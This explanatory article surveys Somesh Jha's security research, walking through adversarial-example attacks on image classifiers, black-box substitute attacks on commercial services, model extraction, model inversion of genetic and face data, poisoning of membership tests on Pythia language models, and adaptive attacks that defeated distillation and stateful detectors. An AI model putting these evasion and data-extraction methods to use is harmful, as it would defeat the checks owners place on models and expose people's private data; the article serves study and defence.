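# Somesh Jha on adversarial machine learning and the security of AI systems

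## Who is Somesh Jha, and what is machine-learning security?

Somesh Jha is a computer scientist at Google and at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he is the Lubar Professor in the Computer Sciences Department. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) lists both affiliations. Jha co-wrote that report, which is about AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser). He works on machine-learning security, also called adversarial machine learning. The field studies how an attacker can make a trained model answer wrongly, copy the model, or learn private facts about the people in its training data, and what the model's owner can do about these attacks.

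Jha says on his own page that his main interests are at the intersection of security and formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a program or circuit meets its specification. He lists adversarial machine learning and privacy as his current work. He does nearly all of his research with others, much of it with his students or a group at Penn State.

### Verification and malware

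Jha studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in New Delhi and then took a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. The Turing Award winner Edmund Clarke supervised him there, according to ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker*. Jha received the doctorate in 1996 and arrived at Wisconsin in 2000, according to a profile at the IMDEA Software Institute. Academic Tree's *Somesh Jha* lists his thesis as *Symmetry and Induction in Model Checking*. Clarke helped to found the field of model checking.

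Model checking is an automatic search through the states that a circuit or program can reach, to find out whether a property written in logic always holds. When the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates it. The number of states multiplies with every added variable, so large designs soon have too many to search. Engineers reduce the number by merging states and checking the smaller, abstract model, but that model can violate the property in ways that the real system cannot.

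*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, a 2000 paper by Clarke, Grumberg, Jha and two others, automated the repair of abstract models that merge too many states. One of its examples is a traffic light that must always turn red again. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", the proof fails because the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", which the merged model can repeat forever. No real light does this, so the counterexample is spurious. The method finds the point where the abstract run stops matching any real run, splits the merged state there and checks again. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, the procedure always ends with either a proof or a genuine error. It found a subtle bug after three rounds of refinement in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which two other model checkers had failed to handle.

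The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't show how much Jha contributed. It credits Robert Kurshan with an earlier technique that used counterexamples in a similar way. In 2015 the Computer-Aided Verification conference gave its annual award to eight people for both lines of work. Jha and Kurshan were among them, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Helmut Veith receives CAV Award* (2015).

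At Wisconsin, Jha turned to malware, or software written to do harm. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha (2003) tested three commercial virus scanners against obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it looks different but behaves the same. Very simple rewrites defeated all three scanners. Christodorescu and Jha then built a prototype detector, SAFE, to withstand common obfuscations. In *Testing malware detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) generated obfuscated programs to measure how well a detector resists evasion. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2005) attributed detectors' failures to pattern matching, which looks at the form of the instructions and ignores what they do. Their alternative took the meaning of the instructions into account.

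Jha also worked on intrusion detection, which means watching a network or a running program for signs of an attack. From 2005 to 2011 he held a CAREER grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science, for a project Neurotree lists as *Combating Malicious Behavior in Commodity Software*.

A virus scanner sorts files into harmful and harmless, and an attacker can make it misclassify a file by changing the file without altering its effect. The later work deals with the same problem in neural networks that classify photographs, and this is the central problem of adversarial machine learning. In verification, though, a model checker needs a specification written in logic, and nobody has written one for "this picture shows a stop sign".

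### Attacking an image classifier

Take a driverless car with a neural network that recognises road signs. The network is a function F. Its input X is a long list of pixel values, and its output Y gives a probability for each kind of sign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a stop sign that any person would still read as a stop sign but that F labels as a speed limit. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a paper that Jha co-wrote, state the search for one as an optimisation problem:

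minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(X + δ) = Y*

Here δ is the change to the pixels, Y* is the output the attacker wants, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance by counting the altered pixels. Solving this exactly is hard because a deep network is neither linear nor convex, so practical attacks approximate the solution. The paper's own attack is also approximate and uses a "saliency map" to choose which pixels to change.

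A network with excellent test scores can still have such weak spots, partly because of what the scores measure. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") that the standard theory of learning guarantees a low average error on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any particular input. A classifier could in principle score 100 per cent and still be wrong about many pictures that ordinary driving never produces, and an attacker can search for those pictures.

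Whether the car is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker might be a vandal who wants the car to run a stop sign, knows nothing about its network and can put stickers on the sign. Or it might be a rival firm that has stolen the network's files and can feed the network any image. A defence that stops the vandal may do nothing against the rival, and a security claim is hard to test without a stated threat model.

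The rival firm can make a white-box attack, which uses knowledge of the model's internals, especially its weights (the numbers set by training). The attacker can use the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker only sends inputs and reads the outputs. Usage varies a little, and the 2016 survey counts even an attacker who knows only part of the training data as white-box.

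An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose the carmaker blurs every picture slightly before passing it to the network. Old adversarial examples may stop working, but an adaptive attacker treats the blur as part of F and solves the optimisation problem again, looking for a change that survives blurring. Beating a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Jha's work has reflected this point since at least 2003, when he and Christodorescu described malware detection as a game between people who obfuscate and people who deobfuscate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper Jha co-wrote, cites the repeated evasion of defences in computer vision as a reason to distrust similar defences for language models.

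### Differential privacy

Fooling a model is an attack on the integrity of its answers. Other attacks aim at confidentiality, and for these the field has a mathematical standard. Suppose the training set for the road-sign classifier contains a photograph that one driver took outside her house. Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on that photograph. A training procedure M that makes some random choices is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

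Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Either dataset can be D, so the bound works in both directions. With ε = 0.1 the factor exp(ε) is about 1.105, so including the photograph can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Someone who studies the model then learns very little about whether the photograph was there. With ε = 5 the factor is about 148, and the guarantee is weak. A small epsilon means strong privacy but usually lower accuracy, because the procedure has to add enough random noise to hide any single record. At ε = 0 the result could not depend on the data at all.

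The guarantee covers only the effect of one person's record. If a model shows that patients with a certain gene need a low dose of some drug, it reveals something about every patient with the gene, including those who never shared their data. This limit matters for model inversion, which means inferring private attributes or training inputs from a model's outputs. Jha and his colleagues studied it on medical data.

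### The 2015 grid of attackers

Jha's 2015 paper with Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Penn State was an early attempt to classify attacks on neural networks. It pairs each of four attacker goals with each of five levels of attacker knowledge.

The mildest goal is confidence reduction, where the network still gives the right answer but with lower confidence. Misclassification means any wrong answer. In targeted misclassification, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and can use any input. Papernot and colleagues cite Nguyen and others, who made images that look like noise to people and got a network to label one a television with high confidence. Source/target misclassification is the most demanding of the four because the attacker must get a given input classified under a chosen label. Szegedy and others had done this by changing a picture of a vehicle in ways people could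 not see, so that their network classified it as an ostrich.

The levels of knowledge run roughly from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training data and network architecture | The training set, the training algorithm and the whole network with its weights |
| Network architecture | The layers, activation functions and weights, without the training set |
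| Training data | A substitute dataset from the same distribution, with no knowledge of the network's design |
| Oracle | The ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times |
| Samples | A collection of inputs and outputs that the attacker could not choose |

The saliency-map attack belongs to the "network architecture" level, and its goal is source/target misclassification. It needs the weights but not the training data. The two weakest levels are compared to two attackers that cryptographers have long distinguished, one who can have messages of their choice encrypted and one who only collects messages along with their encrypted forms. This is how security researchers think, and it brought some discipline to the subject, because two attacks with the same success rate are very different achievements if one needed the weights and the other only a few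 hundred queries.

The grid has limits, some of which its authors state. Its ordering by strength is loose, since an attacker with similar training data but no access to the model is not obviously stronger than one who can query it freely. The grid leaves out tampering with the training process, and it deals only with wrong classifications, so it doesn't cover theft of the model or of private data. It also has no separate entry for knowledge of a defence, which is what makes an attack adaptive.

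It was not the first such scheme either. The 2016 survey says it expands on earlier threat models, and cites the 2015 paper and a 2006 paper by Barreno and others, *Can machine learning be secure?* The survey adds attacks on training, confidentiality and system availability, and follows data from the sensor to the system's action. Papernot, McDaniel, Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman wrote the survey without Jha, and the reference list of *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the same four names for the version that appeared at an IEEE conference that year.

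### Students and the NSF center

Papernot wrote many papers with Jha but was not his student; he was at Penn State with McDaniel. Jha's list of the people he supervised up to 2019, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Graduated Students and Postdocs*, includes Matt Fredrikson but not Papernot. Fredrikson, a co-author of both the 2015 paper and the work on model inversion, finished in June 2015 and took a post at Carnegie Mellon. Mihai Christodorescu, a co-author of the malware papers, finished his doctorate in 2007 and went to IBM. Vinod Ganapathy graduated the same year and became an assistant professor at Rutgers. Jha co-supervised some others, including Jon Giffin, who went to Georgia Tech, and Xi Wu, who went to Google. He and McDaniel also jointly supervised a postdoctoral researcher, Damien Octeau.

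In the autumn of 2018, the NSF funded a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning with a five-year grant of $9.98 million. It was the largest of 225 new projects in the NSF's cybersecurity programme that year, according to Campus Technology's *NSF Invests in Cybersecurity Research* (2018). McDaniel led the center from Penn State, and Jha was the member from Wisconsin. According to Penn State, the other members were Dan Boneh and Percy Liang of Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri of the University of California, San Diego, David Evans of the University of Virginia, and Dawn Song of Berkeley, a co-author of the 2005 malware paper. Besides research, the center planned an online course and summer schools, because few people then had training in both security and machine learning.

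Several of these people have also worked with Jha on AI agents. Christodorescu, now at Google, is the first author of the 2025 report, and Chaudhuri is a co-author. Another co-author, Sarthak Choudhary, is a doctoral student who works with Jha at Wisconsin on attacks ranging from corrupting training data to hiding instructions in the text that a language model reads.

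## How can an attacker fool a model, copy it or extract private data from it?

A white-box attacker can use a model's weights to calculate how to fool it. A black-box attacker, who can't see the weights, can often train a copy of the model and use the copy to plan the attack. A model's answers can also reveal facts about the people in its training data. Jha co-wrote papers on all of these attacks between 2014 and 2020, and a 2025 paper covers privacy attacks on language models.

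### The saliency map attack

Adversarial examples are older than Jha's work on them. In 2004 Dalvi and others fooled linear spam filters by altering the body of an email, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) recount in *Adversarial Examples*. Szegedy and others coined the term about ten years later while studying neural networks. They also found that an example made for one network often fools another with a different design.

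Goodfellow and others then published a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. The fast gradient sign method leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the error, moving every pixel by the same small amount η:

δ = η × sign(∇c(F, X, y))

Here c is the network's error on picture X with correct label y, and ∇c is the rate at which that error changes with each pixel.

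Papernot and colleagues instead wanted to change as few pixels as possible. They expected this to help with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than photographs. Their attack starts from the "forward derivative", a table with one entry for each pair of pixel i and class j. The entry ∂F_j/∂X_i is how fast the network's output for class j rises as pixel i gets brighter. The attacker calculates the table layer by layer from the network's weights.

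The attacker then picks a target class t and scores each pixel. Write a for the pixel's effect on the target class and b for its combined effect on all the other classes:

a = ∂F_t/∂X_i and b = Σ ∂F_j/∂X_i, summed over every class j except t

saliency of pixel i = a × |b| if a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

A pixel ranks high if brightening it raises the network's score for the target class and lowers its scores for the rest. The attacker brightens the highest-ranked pixel, recalculates the derivatives for the new picture and repeats. The loop ends when the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

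In real images, very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the working version looks for the best pair of pixels. Suppose one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither meets both conditions alone, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, do.

A toy network with two inputs shows why small changes can be enough to fool a model. Papernot and colleagues trained it to compute AND, so its output should be 1 only if both inputs are 1. They round fractional inputs to decide the right answer. For the input (1, 0.37), the right answer is 0, and the network's output of 0.11 rounds to 0. But the forward derivative spikes sharply nearby, and at (1, 0.43) the output is 0.95. The right answer is still 0, so changing one input by 0.06 makes the network wrong. Near (1, 0) the derivative is small, so an attacker would have to change the input much more. The training data contained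 only zeros and ones, so it didn't determine where between them the output should switch.

The main experiment used LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, and MNIST, a standard collection of digit images 28 pixels square. Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 images and tried to make LeNet misread each one as each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.10 per cent of the 270,000 attempts. The successful attacks changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels succeeded only 64.7 per cent of the time.

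The attack set the altered pixels to full brightness, so a person can see them as specks. In an online study, participants correctly read 95.3 per cent of unaltered digits and about 90 per cent of digits with up to 14.29 per cent of their pixels changed.

The search over pairs takes far more computation for larger pictures. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 input values and more than 11 billion pairs. The attack repeats the search after every change. Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the method should fail on larger networks, but they tested it only on digits.

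### Attacking through a substitute model

Few attackers have the weights of the model they want to fool. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked models hosted by companies, using only the labels the models returned. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it, and sends them to the target. This relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another, which Szegedy and others had noticed. Earlier versions of the attack required a large labelled training set, but this one used the target's own answers as the labels.

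The attacker starts with a few images, such as ten of each digit, gets their labels from the target and trains a first, poor substitute. The attacker knows the substitute's weights and can therefore calculate the direction in which its output is most sensitive for each image. A step in that direction gives a new image to query:

X_new = X + λ × sign(∂F_label/∂X)

In most of the experiments λ was 0.1. The new images help locate where the target's label changes. The attacker gets them labelled, retrains on the enlarged set and repeats, doubling the set each time. Random noise did not work as queries, probably because it looks nothing like real inputs.

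For the first test, the team uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a service that trained a network automatically and kept its design secret. They ran the same attack on models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. All figures below come from the fast gradient sign method with η = 0.3, where pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Target | Starting images | Queries | Adversarial examples misclassified |
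|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 88.94% |

The trackpad digits were a check that the attack did not depend on images from the target's own dataset. An attacker's substitute model can also be quite inaccurate and still be useful. The one trained on the trackpad digits read only 67.00 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, but its adversarial examples still transferred. In a separate test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71.42 per cent.

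These were real services but not the companies' own products, and reading digits is an easy task. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 is a large change, though people could still read the digits. The attacker did not choose which wrong answer the network gave. As the shift grew, MetaMind's network labelled most of the altered digits 4 or 8.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured transfer between different kinds of model, again on MNIST, in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a paper Jha did not co-write. More than 94 per cent of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are simple linear classifiers, and at least 49 per cent transferred between neural networks trained on separate parts of the data. A decision tree misclassified 87.42 per cent of the examples made for logistic regression. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from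 0.82 to 38.27 per cent depending on the model the examples came from. Letting five different models vote gave limited protection, since the vote was still wrong on up to 44.14 per cent of the examples. Transferability is therefore common but uneven, and an attacker does better with a substitute suited to the target. Amazon's model, the easiest to fool in the table, was a logistic regression, and so was the substitute used against it.

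### Copying a model

Someone who wants to use a model without paying for it needs a more accurate copy. Copying a model by querying it is called model extraction. The main constraint is the number of queries, because many services charge for each one and may notice an unusually large number of them.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri, Giacomelli, Jha and Yan (2020), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that model extraction is nearly the same problem as active learning, which researchers had long studied. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label, because labels are expensive. An attacker extracting a model also chooses examples and pays for labels, but gets them from the target model.

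Suppose a lender's model approves everyone whose credit score is above a secret cutoff between 0 and 1,000. An attacker who picks scores at random needs on the order of a thousand queries to find the cutoff to the nearest point. An attacker who tries 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range needs about ten. Real models have many inputs, so a similar reduction is harder to guarantee. But if active learning needs few labels to learn a type of model, an attacker may need few queries to copy a model of that type.

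In the substitute attack, the attacker also chooses the queries, and Papernot and colleagues found ways to make fewer of them. Doubling a set of 100 images in each of ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. They reduced this to 3,600 by building new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each later round. The substitute then agreed with a neural-network target on 82.90 per cent of test images, compared with 89.28 per cent without the reduction.

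### Inferring a patient's genes from a dosing formula

Jha's work on private data began with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. A research consortium had published a linear formula that predicts a patient's dose from these genes and facts such as age, height and weight. Hospitals usually keep such patient records private, but researchers publish the formulas, so Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* what a formula reveals about the patients.

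Their attack, model inversion, uses the formula backwards. The attacker knows a patient's actual dose y and some background facts, and wants the patient's variant of a gene. The attacker tries every possible variant g, fills in any other unknown facts in every possible way, and chooses the g with the highest total of

π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × …

over all the completed records x that contain g. Here f(x) is the dose the formula predicts for the record, and π(y, f(x)) is the probability that a patient with that prediction really takes dose y. The other factors are the frequencies of each attribute in the population. If the attributes are independent of one another, no attacker with the same information can expect to guess better.

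Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the formula to data from 2,644 patients and kept 853 others for comparison. Always guessing the most common variant of VKORC1 was correct 36 per cent of the time. Model inversion was correct up to 58 per cent of the time, only about 5 percentage points below a model trained on the patient records to predict the variant directly. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which was correct 75 per cent of the time.

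The attack on VKORC1 was only about 3 points more accurate for patients whose records were used to build the formula than for other patients, so most of the attacker's gain came from a real relationship between gene and dose, which differential privacy is not designed to hide. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledged this limit but tested differential privacy because others had proposed it for medical data.

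They tried two differentially private methods. One, private regression, adds noise to the function that the regression minimises, and the other fits the formula to a noisy version of the whole dataset. With private regression at ε = 1, the attacker guessed VKORC1 only 5 points better than the baseline and did no better on the patients in the training data than on the rest. The protection was weaker at ε = 5, and by ε = 20 the private formula leaked nearly as much as the ordinary one. The noisy datasets leaked more than private regression at every setting.

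The team then simulated a clinical trial to see how the noise would affect patients. Each simulated patient started on the standard 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary formula or a dose from a private one. The program adjusted the dose for 90 simulated days, following a real trial's protocol, while a physiological model predicted how the patient's blood would clot. The team used the predicted clotting levels to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

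At ε = 5 and below, the private formulas did worse than the standard dose, with up to 1.26 times the risk of death or other bad outcomes. The standard dose uses no genetic data and so leaks none. The private formulas beat it on some measures only at ε = 20 and above, where they gave little privacy.

The study used simulated patients, a simple model and private methods from the early 2010s, so its result does not rule out a better method. It does show the value of measuring harm to patients. Researchers could not have estimated how many more patients might die from the private formulas' prediction errors alone, because doctors correct a bad starting dose over the following weeks.

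### Reconstructing faces

The warfarin attack has to try every possible value of the unknown attribute, which is feasible for three gene variants but not for a photograph. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, avoided this exhaustive search by using the confidence scores that many services return along with a label.

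Given a face recogniser and a person's name, the attacker searches for the picture that the recogniser assigns to that name with the highest confidence. The attacker uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the pixels a little in whichever direction raises that confidence. The search took as little as 1.4 seconds for some models and 10 to 20 minutes for more complex ones. The resulting pictures were blurred but recognisable. When online workers tried to pick the person out of a line-up, the most skilled were right nearly 95 per cent of the time for the simplest recogniser, and the average over all workers was above 80 per cent. Two more complex networks gave worse results, though still far better than chance.

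The term *model inversion* now covers two different attacks, which *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) distinguishes. The warfarin attack infers an attribute of one person. The face attack constructs a typical member of a class, which threatens privacy because each class in a face recogniser is a single person. The same attack on the class "cat" would produce a generic cat without exposing anyone.

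The 2015 paper also covers decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. An attacker using the older inversion method would have wrongly concluded almost 60 per cent of the time that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year. But the downloadable trees included counts of how many respondents had followed each branch. A new attack that used these counts produced no false positives on two published models when the attacker knew the target was in the training data.

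Rounding the confidence scores greatly weakened the attacks, but Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart had not tested attacks adapted to the rounding. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) describes a stronger inversion attack, which first trains an image generator on public pictures so that the search favours realistic faces. It improved identification accuracy by about 75 per cent over existing work. The paper also proves that more accurate models are more vulnerable to inversion, because an attacker exploits the same correlations that make their predictions good. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), by Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, describes an attack that uses confidence scores to infer single attributes and significantly outperforms earlier ones.

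### Membership inference

The presence of a person's record in a training set can reveal private information, for instance if everyone in the set has the same disease. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish a target model's outputs on its training data from its outputs on other inputs. They tested this attack on models trained by commercial services, including Google's.

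Yeom, Giacomelli, Fredrikson and Jha (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, asked how much such attacks can gain. They defined the attacker's membership advantage as

advantage = Pr[says "member" | member] − Pr[says "member" | not a member]

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. An attacker can gain an advantage from overfitting, which means a model does better on its training data than on new data. Suppose a classifier gets 99 per cent of its training records right and 84 per cent of new ones. An attacker who says "member" whenever the classifier is right has an advantage of 0.99 − 0.84 = 0.15, which is the gap in accuracy. Overfitting is therefore enough to leak membership, but it isn't necessary, because a model can perform equally well on old and new data and still retain information about its training records.

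Differential privacy limits any attacker's advantage to exp(ε) − 1. With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.105, so a private training procedure could not, on average, produce the 15-point gap in the example. With ε = 1 the formula gives 1.72, which has no effect because the advantage cannot exceed 1. Applying the definition in both directions gives a tighter limit, (exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1), or about 0.46 for ε = 1.

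Authors suing AI companies now want to use membership tests to show that a language model learned from their books, and auditors may want to use them to check that a model's training data included minority groups. The tests are weak evidence for these purposes. Many published successes came from comparing members with non-members that differed in some obvious way, so they could be told apart without using the model. It is also unclear whether a paraphrase of a training sentence should count as a member, and some researchers now count close neighbours of a training text as members.

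Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, including Jha, showed in *What Really is a Member?* (2025) that an outsider can reverse the tests' results under either definition. The attacker plants text on the web, where an honest company later collects it for training. To make a test wrongly report that the company trained on a book, the attacker takes a close neighbour of the target passage and swaps words until it no longer counts as a neighbour but still has a similar effect on the model. To hide a true member, the attacker replaces its neighbours with text that barely qualifies as a neighbour and teaches the model little about the target.

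The experiments used the Pythia family of language models, mainly the version with 6.9 billion parameters. Mangaokar and colleagues scored each test by the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. When texts counted as neighbours if they shared a run of seven tokens, the best test scored 0.647 on one dataset before the attack and 0.089 after it. A test based on the 2018 paper by Yeom and others, which uses only the model's error on the text, fell from 0.587 to 0.252. Scores this far below chance mean that the tests usually ranked non-members above members.

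The paper also proves a trade-off between a test's performance on clean data and on poisoned data. When the test's advantage is added up over all thresholds for each kind of data, the sum of the two totals cannot exceed the attacker's error in matching the effect of the original text. If that error is close to zero, any advantage on clean data becomes an equal disadvantage under attack. In the experiments, the tests that did best on clean data tended to do worst after poisoning.

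The attack needed one planted text to hide a member of the training data, but ten to make a non-member look like a member. Mangaokar and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning, a short second round of training, but not on the much larger first round. Their method also uses the base model's internal activations, which are available for Pythia but not for a closed commercial model. When only exact copies counted as members, the best test's score fell from 0.625 to 0.022, but the low score partly reflects that definition. The planted texts in that case were near copies of the supposed non-members, so a test that flagged those non-members had detected something real, although it could not show in court who had planted the text.

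## Which defences against these attacks have held up?

Most defences against adversarial examples have failed when someone designed an attack specifically for them. Jha helped to invent one of the best-known defences that failed, and his groups have since broken several others. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples made against it, has survived such attacks but gives only partial protection. Differential privacy has held up better as a defence for private data because its guarantee is mathematically proven, but it makes models less accurate.

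### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink a network. Hinton and others trained a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel, Jha and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the method to make the second one harder to fool.

The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns a score z for each class into a probability:

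probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_l / T), summed over every class l

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. If two classes have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88 per cent at T = 1 but only 52.5 per cent at T = 20.

The defender trains two networks of the same design at the same high temperature, such as 20 or 100. The first trains on ordinary labels, and the defender records the probabilities it gives for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The second network trains with these probabilities as its labels, and the defender sets its temperature back to 1 for use.

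Papernot and colleagues argued that ordinary labels push a network towards overconfident answers, and that the softer labels would make its output change more gradually around each training image. This would shrink the gradients that attacks such as the saliency map attack rely on to choose which pixels to change.

Defensive distillation at a temperature of T = 100 reduced the success rate of the saliency map attack from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on the MNIST digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The networks' ordinary accuracy dropped by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also reduced the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST from 88.03 per cent to below 1.5 per cent.

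Later that year Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled distilled networks on 100 per cent of the images they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also explained why earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by T. They found that the absolute values of an image's scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the scores are no longer divided. If the top score leads by 200, the runner-up's probability is about exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to go in.

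Carlini and Wagner calculated their gradients from the distilled network's scores instead of its final probabilities, and found adversarial examples almost as close to the original images as those for an undefended network. The average distance had essentially no correlation with the distillation temperature (−0.05). Adversarial examples made for an undefended network also transferred to the distilled one if the first network misclassified them with high enough confidence. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after a correction for the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

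Papernot and colleagues measured the tiny gradients and took them as evidence of robustness. They also reported that an attacker had to change about nine times as many pixels on MNIST, 14.08 per cent instead of 1.55, but they measured this only with the saliency map attack.

### Testing defences with adaptive attacks

Adversarial training does not depend on hiding gradients. In the version by Madry and others, the defender looks for weights θ that minimise

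the average over training images X of: max L(θ, X + δ, y), over every allowed change δ

Here L is the network's error when the correct label is y. At each step, the program finds the change to the image that most increases the current network's error, as far as it can search, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network gets right under attack. By 2023 it was still hard to exceed 67 per cent with adversarial training.

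Some researchers hoped to do better with transductive defences, which update the model on the test inputs, including any that an attacker has altered. The attacker therefore has to fool a model that does not exist yet. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Jha's group, presents attacks that take the updating into account. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the lowest result from any attack in the last column.

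| Defence | Without the defence | Standard attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the training examples most similar to each input | 44.3 | 77.9 | 39.6 |
| Adjust the model to be more certain about the test images | 58.0 | 78.8 | 59.3 |
| Train on labelled training images and unlabelled test images together | 0.0 | 66.6 | 5.5 |
| Repeat adversarial training from scratch with new random numbers | 45.3 | 72.1 | 54.1 |

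The defence in the first row made an adversarially trained network slightly worse. The second had appeared to add more than 20 points but actually added about one. Chen and colleagues proposed the defence in the last row themselves, and it kept a gain of about nine points. They think it works because the defender picks the random numbers after the attacker has committed to a set of images. However, it takes a lot of computation because each new batch of images needs a newly trained model, and a better attack could still reduce that gain.

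Stateful defences are meant to stop black-box attacks, many of which send long runs of nearly identical queries. The service can store past queries and refuse any new one that is too similar, or ban the account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this because defences against white-box attackers had proved so hard to find. Its scheme relied on other defences to stop attacks that use a substitute model. In the reported tests of a later system, Blacklight, none of the black-box attacks succeeded.

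Feng, Hooda and colleagues at Michigan and Wisconsin, including Jha, tested Blacklight and three similar systems in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Attacks that adapted to the defence raised the success rate from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent on several datasets. The extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18 on commercial services. Attackers can learn how the detector works from its refusals. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of ordinary queries, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. Much of the same team proved upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these systems in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023). Catching more attacks means refusing more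 honest customers, such as someone who uploads several photographs of the same scene.

### When theory promises robustness

Experiments can only rule out attacks that someone has tried, so Jha also worked on proofs. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied one of the simplest classifiers, k-nearest neighbours, which stores its training examples and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest ones. The classifier's robustness radius at an input is the distance to the nearest point that gets a different label.

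If k is fixed, more data can make a k-nearest-neighbour classifier easier to fool. Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels in some region are wrong at random. As training examples fill the region, the nearest mislabelled example to any input gets closer, and an attacker only has to move the input there. With k = 1, accuracy in the region approaches 82 per cent while the robustness radius shrinks to zero. The radius also shrinks to zero for any other fixed k, because a group of k mislabelled examples will eventually appear close to any input.

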